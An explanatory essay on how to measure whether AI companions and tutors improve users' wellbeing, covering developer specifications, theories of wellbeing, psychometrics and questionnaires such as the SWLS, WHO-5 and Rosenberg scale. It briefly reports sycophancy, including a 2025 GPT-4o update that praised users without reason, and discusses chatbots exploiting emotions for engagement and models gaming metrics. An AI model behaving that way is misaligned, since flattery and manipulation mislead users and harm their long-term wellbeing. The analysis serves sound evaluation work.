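# Measuring whether AI companions and tutors improve their users' wellbeing

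## What the goals are and how a goal becomes a measurement

An AI companion is a conversational AI that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. Some companies build products for this purpose, but people also use general-purpose chatbots as companions. Anthropic says that its Claude model "is not designed for emotional support and connection" in a post about people who use it that way. An AI tutor is a conversational AI that helps a student learn, with or without a teacher present. A teenager can use the same chatbot as both a companion and a tutor.

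Developers say they want AI companions and tutors to be good for their users. Testing whether these products are good for users requires deciding what "good for" means and then finding a way to measure it numerically.

### What developers say they want

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants its models to have, and Anthropic uses the text in training. Claude should attend to users' wellbeing by caring about their "long-term flourishing" as well as what they want right now. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and then Claude can simply provide it, but that may not suit someone who has said they want to become a better programmer. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while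 showing that it cares about the person having other support too. Claude should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives, and not in the way of apps designed to capture attention.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The last two bear most directly on wellbeing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. *OpenAI Updates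 Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. In OpenAI's example, the model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was more concrete about companions. Its rule "Respect real-world ties" barred the model from entering any kind of relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human ones, and neither developers nor users could switch the rule off. In one of its examples, a user says they feel a little lonely tonight. The model may reply warmly and ask what would help, but it may not say it wishes it could be there to hold the user.

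These are statements of intent, and both companies say that their models do not always behave as described. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the well-known April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it agreed with users and praised them without good reason, although the Model Spec prohibited this. The wording is also a problem. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the new Spec have overdetermined answers and give little help with difficult cases. The wording also makes wellbeing hard to measure, because "flourishing", "agency" and "care" are not yet defined as quantities. Four narrower goals cover much of what these terms could mean for a companion or a tutor: that users are happier, think well of themselves, understand themselves, and grow morally. These goals also still need to be turned into something measurable.

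### Three accounts of wellbeing

Part of the gap between the goal and its measurement is philosophical. Philosophers usually sort accounts of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

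These usually give the same answer, but they give different answers for, say, a sixty-year-old man who lives alone after a divorce. He talks to an AI companion for two hours a night and enjoys it, but he now plays cards with friends about twice a month, down from twice a week.

For a hedonist, wellbeing is the sum of a person's good and bad feelings over time. If a user's evenings with an AI companion are more pleasant than the evenings they replaced, he is better off so far. But his later feelings count too, and a mood rating taken tonight can't show whether his friendships will lapse and leave him miserable in three years.

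Under the desire account, the verdict depends on which desires count. At nine in the evening he wants to talk to the companion, but on a calmer morning he might say that he wants to keep his friends. Many defenders of this account give priority to what a person would want after thinking it over with the facts in view, and nobody has asked him what that would be. Getting what one wants is also different from feeling as if one has it. If he wants somebody to care how his day went, and the software does not care, that desire goes unmet however pleasant the conversation.

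The lost card games count as a loss on an objective list even if he never misses them. Pleasure is usually on the list too, so the companion gets some credit, but the lists do not include weights, and someone has to decide how much the pleasure counts against the lost games. The charge of paternalism is also strongest here, because a company that acts on such a list is telling an adult that he should go out more.

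The developers' documents draw on all three accounts. Askell and colleagues want people to leave a conversation "feeling better off", which is about feelings. Their test of endorsement on reflection belongs to the desire account. When they count encouraging genuine connection and supporting growth as signs of real care, they come close to the list account. OpenAI's rule on real-world ties, which users could not waive, was also close to the list account. A mixture may be sensible for a company whose users disagree about what a good life is, but it leaves the choice of account to whoever does the measuring. One researcher could record the man's mood, another could ask whether he endorses the habit, and a third could count his evenings with friends. They might report opposite results without any of them having made an error.

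### From goal to target

A team that wants its companion to make users happier has to make several choices before it can measure whether the companion does.

| Link | What it is | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the team wants, in ordinary words | The companion should make users happier |
| Construct | The quality to measure, which nobody can observe directly | Satisfaction with life as a whole |
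| Indicator | Something observable that should move with the construct | Users' own reports of how satisfied they are |
| Instrument | The questionnaire, task or scoring procedure that yields a number | A short questionnaire by email every four weeks, with scores from 0 to 10 |
| Target | The value to reach, for whom, by when and against what comparison | After three months, new users average 0.4 points more than similar people without access |

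The step from goal to construct goes wrong when a word covers two things and the team picks the more convenient one. "Happier" can mean having more pleasant feelings from day to day or being more satisfied with one's life. The man with the companion could easily feel better day to day while becoming less satisfied with his life, and feelings change faster. Careful definitions help, up to a point. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines "emotional reliance" as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. This definition gives two consequences to look for, but someone still has to decide what counts as "unhealthy" and how likely those consequences must be.

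An indicator fails when it changes for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, users may write more cheerful messages because they are happier, or because they are matching the companion's cheerful tone. The tempting indicators are proxies, which a team measures in place of the quantity that matters because they are easier or quicker to observe. Return visits are an obvious proxy for wellbeing, but a user may come back the next day because they are happy or because they have nobody else to talk to.

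Anthropic's work on disempowerment is a more careful example. It grades several constructs from none to severe, so raters know what to look for at each level. "Reality distortion potential" runs from accurate information with appropriate humility, through sycophancy, to confirming delusional beliefs. "Vulnerability" runs from a stable user with good support to someone in acute crisis. The first scale rates only the potential for distortion, since a transcript can show that the AI confirmed a delusion without showing what the user went on to believe.

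Survey results depend heavily on who asks and when. When the companion itself asks at the end of a pleasant chat, users are in a good mood and inclined to answer politely. Surveys also miss people who have stopped using the companion. If 60 of 100 users rate their happiness at 7 and 40 rate it at 4, the average is 5.8. If 30 of the less happy users then quit, the average among those who remain is about 6.6. The companion appears to have raised happiness by almost 0.8 points, even though nobody is any happier.

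An instrument can also measure something close to the construct instead of the construct itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and new benchmarks that cover emotional reliance, among other things. OpenAI reports that its update cut the responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. That reduction is useful, but it describes the model's replies. Emotional reliance is a state of the user, and the figure doesn't show whether users became less reliant.

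Setting the target adds another risk, known as Goodhart's law. Once bonuses or model training depend on a number, people and models find ways to raise it without improving what it is meant to measure. An average can also hide the users who matter most, since a gain of 0.4 points might combine small gains for nearly everyone with a steep fall for a few isolated heavy users.

### Validity, reliability, effect size and random assignment

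Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the construct it is named after. Researchers can't check this directly because the construct is unobservable, so they gather several kinds of evidence. Scores on a happiness questionnaire, for example, should agree with other measures of happiness, such as ratings by people who know the respondent well. The scores should also predict the outcomes that happiness is expected to predict, and they should not mostly measure something else, such as the wish to make a good impression.

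An instrument is reliable if it gives about the same score when nothing has changed, and if two raters using it give the same transcript about the same grade. An instrument can be reliable without being valid. If a companion asks a user every night "Did I cheer you up?" and he always says yes out of courtesy, his answers are consistent but may be unrelated to his mood.

The textbook model treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the true scores' share of the total variance:

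reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Noise of this kind makes real effects look smaller than they are.

Effect size puts a difference between two groups on a common scale, usually by dividing it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread around their average:

effect size = (average with the companion − average without it) / SD

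If the SD on the 0-to-10 questionnaire is 2 points, the target of 0.4 points is an effect of 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile. Random error inflates the SD, so the observed effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, a true effect of 0.25 SD would be observed as 0.20 SD.

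Effect size is how large a difference is, while statistical significance concerns whether chance alone could plausibly have produced it. A company with 100,000 people in each group can detect an effect of 0.02 SD, which hardly anyone would notice in their own life, while a researcher with 50 in each group can easily miss an effect of 0.2 SD.

None of this establishes what caused a difference. If a survey finds that people with AI companions are lonelier than people without them, the companions may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought out companions. Following the same people over time does not settle the question either. A man who downloads the app in the worst month after his divorce would probably feel somewhat better three months later even without it.

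Random assignment deals with both problems by letting chance decide who gets the companion. In a large enough trial, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference. The result is an average, so it doesn't show how this particular man would have fared without the app. It also depends on what the other group did, since a companion might improve wellbeing more than an evening with nothing to do but less than a card game.

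### Two meanings of engagement

Product teams usually use "engagement" to mean how much people use a product, as measured by session length, messages sent, or return visits. In education, the word more often means the attention and effort a student puts into a task.

"Engagement" can mean how much students use a tutor or how much effort they put into learning, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose one student spends fifty minutes pasting homework questions into a tutor and copying out the answers, while another spends twelve minutes stuck on a single problem, solves it and closes the app. The first student would score much higher on an engagement metric based on time in the app. When a company says that its tutor increased engagement, a school should ask which kind it means. Reports would be clearer if they used "engagement" only for use of the product and "effort" for the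 work students put into learning.

Developers know that use can be a poor guide to benefit. Anthropic says it wants to avoid AIs that exploit users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Logs record how long users spend on a site, but developers need a separate measure of benefit to tell how much of that time is beneficial.

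### Where the evidence comes from

Questionnaires and tasks are the basic instruments, and most claims about users' wellbeing are based on them. Benchmarks score what the AI says, often using an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies against a written rubric. They are quick, and developers can run them before release, but tests on scripted prompts involve no real users, so they can't measure changes in wellbeing. Comparisons over time also need care. OpenAI reports broad improvement on its own test scenarios, but notes that a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer policies.

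Randomised trials give the best evidence on cause, but they usually last only weeks and rely on volunteers. Studies of people who already use AI can cover habits formed over years and heavy users whom a trial might never recruit, but researchers don't know what made those people different to begin with. Company records cover far more people than either, in great detail, but they mainly track how much people use the product. For example, they would show that a man spends two hours a night with his AI companion, but would contain nothing about his friends.

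## Questionnaires for happiness, loneliness and self-esteem

Company records can't show whether users are happy, so a team that builds an AI companion or tutor has to ask them. The team seldom needs to write its own questions, because psychologists have been asking similar ones for decades. Six existing questionnaires cover most of what it would want to know about how users feel and what they think of themselves. All six rely on self-report, in which people describe their own state.

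| Questionnaire | What people rate | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS) | Their life as a whole | 5 | 5 to 35 |
| PANAS | Positive and negative feelings, over a period the researcher chooses | 20 | 10 to 50 for each kind |
| WHO-5 | How they have felt over the last two weeks | 5 | 0 to 100 |
| PERMA-Profiler | Five areas of wellbeing | 23, of which 15 are core | 0 to 10 for each area |
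| UCLA Loneliness Scale, short forms | Lack of company, feeling left out | 3 or 8 | Varies between studies |
| Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale | Their own worth | 10 | 10 to 40, or 0 to 30 |

### Satisfaction with life

The psychologist Ed Diener and three colleagues published the SWLS in 1985. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), which takes about a minute according to the University of Illinois' *Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*. The first statement, as worded in *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences*, is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". The last is "if I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". None of the statements is about health, money or friends. Respondents can weigh these however they like, as Pavot and Diener (1993) explain in *Review of the satisfaction with life scale*. Because people compare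 their life with their own ideal, the SWLS suits the desire account of wellbeing better than the hedonist one.

Most people score fairly high on life satisfaction. Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, surveyed almost 5,000 adults in Leipzig twice, six years apart. The average was 27.0 both times, with an SD of about 5.2. *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older* lists the usual bands, in which 26 to 30 means satisfied and 31 to 35 means extremely satisfied. Scores from the two Leipzig surveys correlated at 0.66. Earlier studies found correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 over two to ten weeks.

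That stability is reassuring, but it also makes the SWLS slow to show a product's effects. Two of the five statements are about a person's whole life so far, and three months with a companion can hardly change whether someone would live the last forty years differently. Hinz and colleagues found that the last statement contributed least to both the total score and changes in it. They also found that people who skipped the second survey had scored about a point lower in the first, so drop-out can inflate the average here too. Comparisons between countries also need care. *Cross-cultural validity of four quality of life scales* cites studies in Russia, the United States, Norway and Greenland that found hints of cultural bias in how people answer.

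### Feelings over days and weeks

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) measures feelings, which psychologists call "affect". Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988), in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, chose ten positive words, such as "enthusiastic", "alert" and "proud", and ten negative ones, such as "upset", "guilty" and "nervous". People rate how strongly they have felt each one, and the two sets are scored separately. The scores correlate only weakly (between −0.12 and −0.23), which is useful because a companion might ease distress without adding joy.

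Watson and colleagues achieved this independence by starting from 60 mood words and keeping those that tracked one dimension and were almost unrelated to the other. As Harmon-Jones, Bastian and Harmon-Jones (2016) point out in *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire*, this left out "happy", "joyful" and "sad", and the remaining words mostly describe energised states. Positive scores can also rise when people get angry. A user who ends a chat calm and contented could get a low positive score, so PANAS is a poor choice for evaluating a companion meant to soothe people. PANAS also has no accepted cut-off for a worrying score, according to *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*.

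Scores depend on the period the question covers. In Watson and colleagues' student samples, the average negative score was 16.3 when the question was about today and 19.5 when it was about the past few weeks, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. A team that changed the wording between two surveys could easily mistake this difference for an effect of its product.

The WHO-5 covers some of what PANAS misses. In the version that the World Health Organization republished (WHO, 2024), people say how much of the last two weeks they have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found their daily life interesting. Each answer scores 0 to 5 points, and multiplying the sum by four gives a score out of 100. The question about sleep suits a product that people use late at night, although other causes of poor sleep, such as a new baby, would lower the answer just as much.

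WHO suggests treating a WHO-5 score below 50 as a sign of poor wellbeing and a reason to look further, for example for depression. *Course of well-being and mental health in Switzerland during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports pooled figures from a systematic review in which the WHO-5 flagged 86% of people with depression and correctly cleared 81% of people without it. At those rates, if 100 of a companion's 1,000 users are depressed, the WHO-5 would flag 86 of them and 171 of the others, so only about a third of the flagged users would be depressed. A company could reasonably use the result to offer users help, but it would be a bad basis for announcing how many are ill.

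*Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index* (2025) provides comparison scores from 2,515 people in Germany. They averaged about 68 out of 100, with scores clustered towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for a product to show a gain. Evidence is mixed on whether scores mean the same thing across cultures.

### Flourishing and loneliness

The PERMA-Profiler is broader and is based on the psychologist Martin Seligman's theory that wellbeing consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. In *The PERMA-Profiler*, Butler and Kern (2016) used data from 7,188 people to cut hundreds of candidate questions down to three for each element, and added eight on topics such as negative emotion, loneliness and physical health. "Engagement" here means absorption in what one is doing, so a user who loses three hours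 to a conversation with a companion might report high engagement.

Psychologists disagree about whether PERMA's five elements add anything to older measures. *Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) compared PERMA with subjective wellbeing, an older measure that combines life satisfaction and feelings. The correlation was 0.98, according to The Creativity Post's *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?*, and the researchers concluded that the two measure the same thing. A defender of PERMA can answer that its elements were only meant as the building blocks of wellbeing. The OECD, whose guidelines national statistical offices use, still recommends separate questions on life evaluation, feelings and eudaimonia, which is roughly the sense that one's life has meaning and purpose.

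The correlation comes from comparing different people, and people who are doing well tend to do well in most respects. It doesn't show that the elements change together when a person adds one new thing to their life. A companion could plausibly raise positive emotion while relationships decline, and a single total score would hide both changes.

Researchers usually measure loneliness with a separate questionnaire. The full UCLA Loneliness Scale, developed in the 1970s, has 20 items. The three-item version covers how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Researchers score the short forms differently. The original three-item version runs from 3 to 9, the German WHO-5 survey used 0 to 12, and Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, scored an eight-item version from 1 to 4. A half-point drop could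 be trivial in one study and large in another, so comparing them requires converting the change to standard deviations (SDs). In their trial, which MIT and OpenAI ran together, the SD at the start was 0.77.

Loneliness scores also depend on whether users count the AI as company. Somebody who talks to an AI companion every night may no longer feel that he lacks companionship, and his score will fall even if he now sees nobody. He may be answering honestly, and a hedonist may count the fall as an improvement, but it isn't evidence about his friendships. Fang and colleagues dealt with this by asking separately how much people socialised with family and friends.

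### Why mood after a chat differs from life satisfaction

In experience sampling, researchers send short questions to people's phones several times a day, often at random moments, for a week or two. Participants might rate how cheerful and how tense they feel right now, and note what they are doing and with whom. They don't have to remember how they felt days ago or average their feelings over two weeks. Researchers can also compare each participant's mood before a chat with the AI, just after it, the next morning, and on evenings spent doing something else.

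Surveys that prompt people several times a day have to be short, because few people will answer twenty questions each time. Harmon-Jones and colleagues note that shorter measures tend to be less reliable, and they cite research suggesting that two to four items is the best compromise. Missed prompts are a worse problem because people don't miss them at random. For example, someone who ignores his phone while he is with friends will leave some of his happiest evenings out of the data.

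Experience sampling can show that a chat is associated with a better mood, but not that it improves the user's life. A low mood might have lifted anyway, and moods are short-lived. When Watson and colleagues retested students after eight weeks, ratings of negative feelings "right now" correlated at only 0.45 with the earlier ratings, compared with 0.71 for negative feelings "in general".

Mood after each chat and long-term wellbeing can also diverge over time. In *Position*, their case for training AI to serve long-term wellbeing, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer is pleasant and may be harmless alone, but weeks of them can delay the user in looking at the situation honestly. Mood ratings taken after every chat would be good throughout. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues recommend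 that companies follow up with willing users days or weeks later, and suggest using the SWLS and the PERMA-Profiler.

### How much one person's score must change

Suppose a user scores 18 on the SWLS in March and 23 in June. He may be more satisfied with his life, or he may have slept badly before the March survey. Clinical researchers often use a formula from Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax (1991) to judge whether one person's change exceeds measurement noise:

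reliable change index = change / (SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability))

The typical error in a single score is SD × √(1 − reliability). A change is the difference between two scores with independent errors of the same size, so its typical error is √2 times as large. The index is the change divided by this larger error. If the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, noise alone would produce a change that large only about 5% of the time.

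With an SD of 6 and a reliability of 0.84, the typical error in one SWLS score is 6 × √0.16 = 2.4 points. The reliability figure is the one-month retest correlation that NovoPsych, a provider of psychological tests, quotes for the scale. The typical error in the difference between two scores is 2.4 × √2 = 3.4 points, and 1.96 times that is 6.65. Scores are whole numbers, so this user's score would have to change by at least 7 points. His 5-point gain has an index of about 1.5, below the required 1.96, even though it took him from "slightly dissatisfied" to "slightly satisfied" in the usual bands.

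The threshold depends on which measure of reliability is used in the formula. With the Leipzig SD of 5.2, it is 5 points using the questionnaire's internal consistency of 0.88 (how well the five answers agree on one occasion) and 8 points using the ten-week retest correlation of 0.70. Internal consistency doesn't include the error from good and bad days, while with a retest over many weeks, some real change is counted as noise. A retest after a few weeks is a sensible compromise, but a team should choose its reliability figure before it sees the results.

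None of this applies to group averages, where individual errors largely cancel out. In a trial with 500 people in each group and an SD of 6, a difference of 1.2 points would be about three times its standard error, even if hardly anyone's score had changed by 7 points. But among 10,000 users whose satisfaction hasn't changed at all, roughly 250 will appear to have improved "reliably", and their testimonials could wrongly suggest that the product works.

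### Adaptation, shifting standards and polite answers

People get used to new things, so an AI companion may cheer a user up for a month and then stop having that effect. If the user's score rises and then falls back, the questionnaire has correctly measured a benefit that faded. It would be misleading to stop measuring after four weeks and advertise the peak.

Shifting standards are harder to deal with. The first SWLS statement has people compare their life with their ideal, and the ideal can change. A man who used to want a table full of friends may come to want a quiet evening without arguments, and his score will rise although his life is the same. His score could also fall if months of telling stories to an always patient AI companion make his friends seem impatient. Researchers call this change in standards response shift. At the end of a study, they sometimes ask people to rate their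 earlier life again by their present standards, but those answers depend on imperfect memory. Counting something concrete alongside the ratings, such as evenings with friends, is a useful check.

People also give answers that make them look good or that they think the researcher wants. Harmon-Jones and colleagues describe a test in which Erik Pettersson and Eric Turkheimer paired PANAS words with opposites that sound equally good, such as "proud" with "humble". If people were responding to the words' meaning, those who called themselves proud should have been less likely to call themselves humble. Instead, the main pattern in the answers correlated at 0.96 with how desirable other people judged the words to be.

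Random assignment doesn't remove the bias caused by polite answers. People know whether they received a companion and can usually guess that it is supposed to help, so only the group that received one has a reason to be polite about it. Giving the other group a different app that seems just as promising would reduce the bias, as would having someone other than the companion's maker send out the questions.

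### Self-esteem as a goal

The sociologist Morris Rosenberg published his self-esteem scale in 1965. People rate how far they agree with ten statements, half of them favourable ("I feel that I have a number of good qualities") and half unfavourable ("At times I think I am no good at all"), and researchers reverse the scores for the unfavourable half. Some people respond differently to negative wording regardless of what they think of themselves, which makes the total less accurate. Rosenberg meant to measure self-respect, the feeling of being good enough, but a conceited person and one with well-founded self-respect can get the same score. The score also doesn't show how clear or stable a person's self-image is, which psychologists measure separately as self-concept clarity.

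California made self-esteem a policy goal in 1986, when it set up a Task Force to Promote Self-Esteem and Personal and Social Responsibility at the urging of state legislator John Vasconcellos. The task force's final report, *Toward a State of Esteem* (1990), presented self-esteem as a likely "social vaccine" against problems such as crime, drug abuse and school failure. The evidence for this was already weak. University of California academics had reviewed it for the project in *The Social Importance of Self-Esteem* (1989), and the sociologist Neil Smelser conceded in the introduction that the associations they found were disappointingly low.

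In 2003, Roy Baumeister, Jennifer Campbell and colleagues reviewed a much larger literature to see whether high self-esteem causes better outcomes. They found that it correlates modestly with school performance, but partly because doing well raises self-esteem. People with high self-esteem rate themselves as more likeable and attractive, but other people's ratings mostly don't agree. High self-esteem did not keep teenagers from smoking, drinking or taking drugs. People with high self-esteem were more willing to take the initiative. High self-esteem was also strongly linked to happiness, though the research had not clearly shown that it causes happiness. The researchers recommended praising people for good conduct and real improvement rather than regardless of what they do.

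A randomised experiment by Donelson Forsyth and colleagues (2007) tested something closer to what a flattering tutor might do. Students who had done badly in a psychology exam received practice questions by email, and some also received messages encouraging them to feel good about themselves. Among the weakest, those who got the messages did worse in the final exam than those who got only the questions. This is one small study, but its result is the opposite of what the task force would have predicted.

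Some researchers have since defended the importance of self-esteem. Julia Sowislo and Ulrich Orth (2013) pooled studies that followed people over time and found that low self-esteem predicted later depression (−0.16) more strongly than depression predicted later low self-esteem (−0.08). Orth and Richard Robins (2022) reviewed such studies across relationships, school, work and health, and concluded that high self-esteem brings mostly small benefits in all four areas. Following people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, but these studies observe self-esteem that people acquired in ordinary life, which may be quite different from self-esteem that a chatbot supplies through compliments.

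The psychologist Mark Leary's sociometer theory helps to explain why the difference matters. It holds that self-esteem works like a gauge of how much other people accept us. A companion that tells a user every night how perceptive and kind he is could make him more likely to agree that he has a number of good qualities, which would raise his self-esteem score. But his friends would like him no better, and praise for a bad short story would not improve it. He might even put less work into the next one.

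Researchers can't distinguish these cases with the Rosenberg scale, because users rate themselves on every item. Training a model to raise the score would probably make it sycophantic. It is safer to track self-esteem alongside something praise can't directly change, such as how a tutor's students do on a test without its help, or a friend's account of how an AI companion's user is doing.

### Scales for relationships with AI

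The older questionnaires were written when a companion was a person or a pet. In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) set out to measure the relationship with an AI itself. Banks defines machine companionship as a coordinated connection between a person and a machine that people value for its own sake, that unfolds over time, and that feels positive.

Banks and another scholar wrote 54 statements to match the definition and cut them to 44 after comments from four experts. Each statement began with "My connection with" and the name of the participant's AI. 467 people who talk to AI socially pasted in two of their chats to prove that they had a companion, then rated all 44 statements. Banks then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people answer in similar ways, and kept only the 12 that clearly belonged to a single group. Seven of them form a group called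 "Eudaimonic Exchange", which includes "makes me better" and "is fulfilling". The other five form "Connective Coordination", which includes "involves mutual care" and "is a strong bond".

To test validity, Banks checked whether scores correlated with other measures as the theory predicted, and many did. For example, people with higher scores on either part tended to pick a picture in which circles for themselves and the AI overlapped more. One prediction failed badly. People who scored higher on Eudaimonic Exchange were expected to have fewer practical motives for using the AI, but they had more. A second sample of 249 people supported the split into two parts, though the statistical fit was mixed. Eudaimonic Exchange was weakly linked to lower loneliness in the first sample but not in the second.

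This scale is respectable early work, and a team could use it to learn how users experience a companion. A high score is not evidence of wellbeing, though. The definition already includes positive feeling and the final statements are all favourable, so an isolated user with an intense attachment could score near the top. The final scale also keeps no statement about time, although time is part of the definition. About three-quarters of the first sample had a general-purpose chatbot in mind, and Banks recruited mainly English speakers in Britain and the United States.

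Dependence needs a separate scale. Fang and colleagues measured distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it on a scale from 1 to 5. After a week of use, the average was 1.45. Because most people score near the bottom, researchers can use such a scale to detect growing dependence in a few users far more easily than to detect a product reducing it.

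## Measuring self-knowledge and moral development

Users are the best judges of whether they feel lonely, but not necessarily of whether they understand themselves, because people who are wrong about themselves usually don't know it. *Thinking Assistants* (2023) cites research in which people's self-assessments correlated at only 0.29, on average, with external standards. Researchers have asked users of Claude to rate how well they know themselves, but a companion could also easily raise that rating by giving someone a flattering and false account of his character.

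Moral growth is even harder to measure than self-knowledge, because users can be wrong about whether they have become better people, and people disagree about what a better person is.

### How settled a self-image is

The psychologist Jennifer Campbell and her colleagues published the self-concept clarity scale in 1996. They defined clarity as how confident, consistent and stable a person's beliefs about themselves are. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 5. Ten of the statements describe confusion, such as "My beliefs about myself often conflict with one another", so researchers reverse their scores.

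None of this tests whether the beliefs are true. If the divorced man with the AI companion is certain that he is easygoing, he would get a high score even if his card-playing friends find him touchy. If the companion helped him notice how often he takes offence, his score might well fall, although he had learned something.

The scale also overlaps with self-esteem. Campbell and her colleagues found a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the two, so a gain in clarity may just mean that a user likes himself more. They also found lower clarity among Japanese students than among Canadian ones, and a low score may be less of a problem where people expect to be different with different people. The scale is probably most useful as a warning. A steep fall in scores among a companion's heaviest users would be worth investigating, whether or not their earlier beliefs about themselves were accurate.

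*Future You* (2025) used the Self-Reflection and Insight Scale in an experiment with AI-generated versions of people's future selves. The scale has a similar limitation because it relies on people to rate their own insight.

### Agreement with friends

Researchers can test a user's self-knowledge by comparing his view of himself with his friends' view of him. The user rates himself on, say, twenty traits, a few people who know him well rate him on the same traits, and the researchers calculate how closely the two sets of ratings agree.

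Raw agreement between users' ratings of themselves and their friends' ratings of them is misleading, because nearly everyone rates both themselves and their friends as more kind than cruel. Even a stranger's guesses would agree fairly well with a user's ratings. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average rating for each trait before comparing. If a user gives himself 6 out of 7 for patience and most people give themselves 5, he claims one point more than usual. If his friends give him 3 and friends usually give 5, they see two points less than usual, so the disagreement is about him in particular.

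Simine Vazire (2010) compared people's ratings of themselves and their friends' ratings of them with their behavior in a laboratory and their test scores. People judged their own anxiety better than their friends did, friends judged intelligence and creativity better, and both did about equally well on talkativeness. So a team should ask friends about qualities that friends can see and that people have a motive to misjudge in themselves.

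The method has a practical problem for AI companions in particular, because users choose which friends to nominate and the most isolated may have nobody. Agreement can also rise without any improvement in self-knowledge if a user repeats the companion's account of him until his friends believe it.

### Forecasting one's own behaviour

People who know themselves should be able to predict what they will do. But people tend to be too optimistic in these predictions, especially when the behaviour is admirable. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked Cornell students before a charity flower sale whether they would buy a daffodil. Of those asked, 83% said they would, but only 43% did. The students were more realistic about their peers, predicting that 56% would buy one.

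A companion or tutor could collect such forecasts cheaply, since users talk about their plans anyway. Say a student plans to revise on three evenings a week, and every Sunday she states how likely she is to manage it. A team can score her forecasts with a formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = mean of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if she keeps the plan and 0 if she doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. Suppose she keeps the plan in 6 of 10 weeks. If she forecast 90% every week, she was off by 0.1 in six weeks and by 0.9 in the other four:

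(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33

If she forecast 60% every week, her score is better:

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = (0.96 + 1.44) / 10 = 0.24

If someone makes the same forecast every week, her score equals (forecast − rate)² + rate × (1 − rate), where the rate is how often she keeps the plan. The second term is 0.24 here whatever she forecasts, so 0.24 is the best score she can get without varying her forecast. Her overconfidence adds 0.3², or 0.09.

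A forecast of 50% every week would score 0.25, so knowing her own average barely improves her score. Predicting which weeks will go wrong helps more. If she keeps the plan in four of five quiet weeks and two of five busy ones, forecasts of 80% and 40% improve her score to 0.20.

The Brier score is the only one of these three approaches that checks a belief about oneself against what happens, which makes it attractive as a target. It is also easy to game. A student who plans to open her textbook once a week and always does so can get a perfect score of 0 without any insight. A fairer measure compares each person's score with what she would have got by forecasting her own average every week. Ten weeks is also a short record. Someone who keeps her plan 60% of the time in the long run has about a one in six chance of keeping it in at least eight of ten weeks.

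Predicting their own behavior can also change what people do. Steven Sherman (1980) had some people predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity, and almost half said yes. When somebody later made the request, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. A tutor's designers might welcome that effect, but they shouldn't report it as self-knowledge.

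### What happens when people reflect with an AI

People have long used diaries to understand themselves. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out that a chatbot, unlike a diary, responds, and so can shape the story a person tells about himself. That could help someone who is stuck, but it could also leave him with a story that isn't his own.

In a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues, young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly the same questions in a written survey. In the larger of its two studies, 224 people completed the trial, and both groups wrote about 1,400 words each. The differences between the groups were small. The AI group ended less committed to their career plans and more doubtful, with a weaker sense that their lives had purpose (a standardised difference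 of −0.08). But they were more flexible about their careers, and a month later they had explored a wider range of options.

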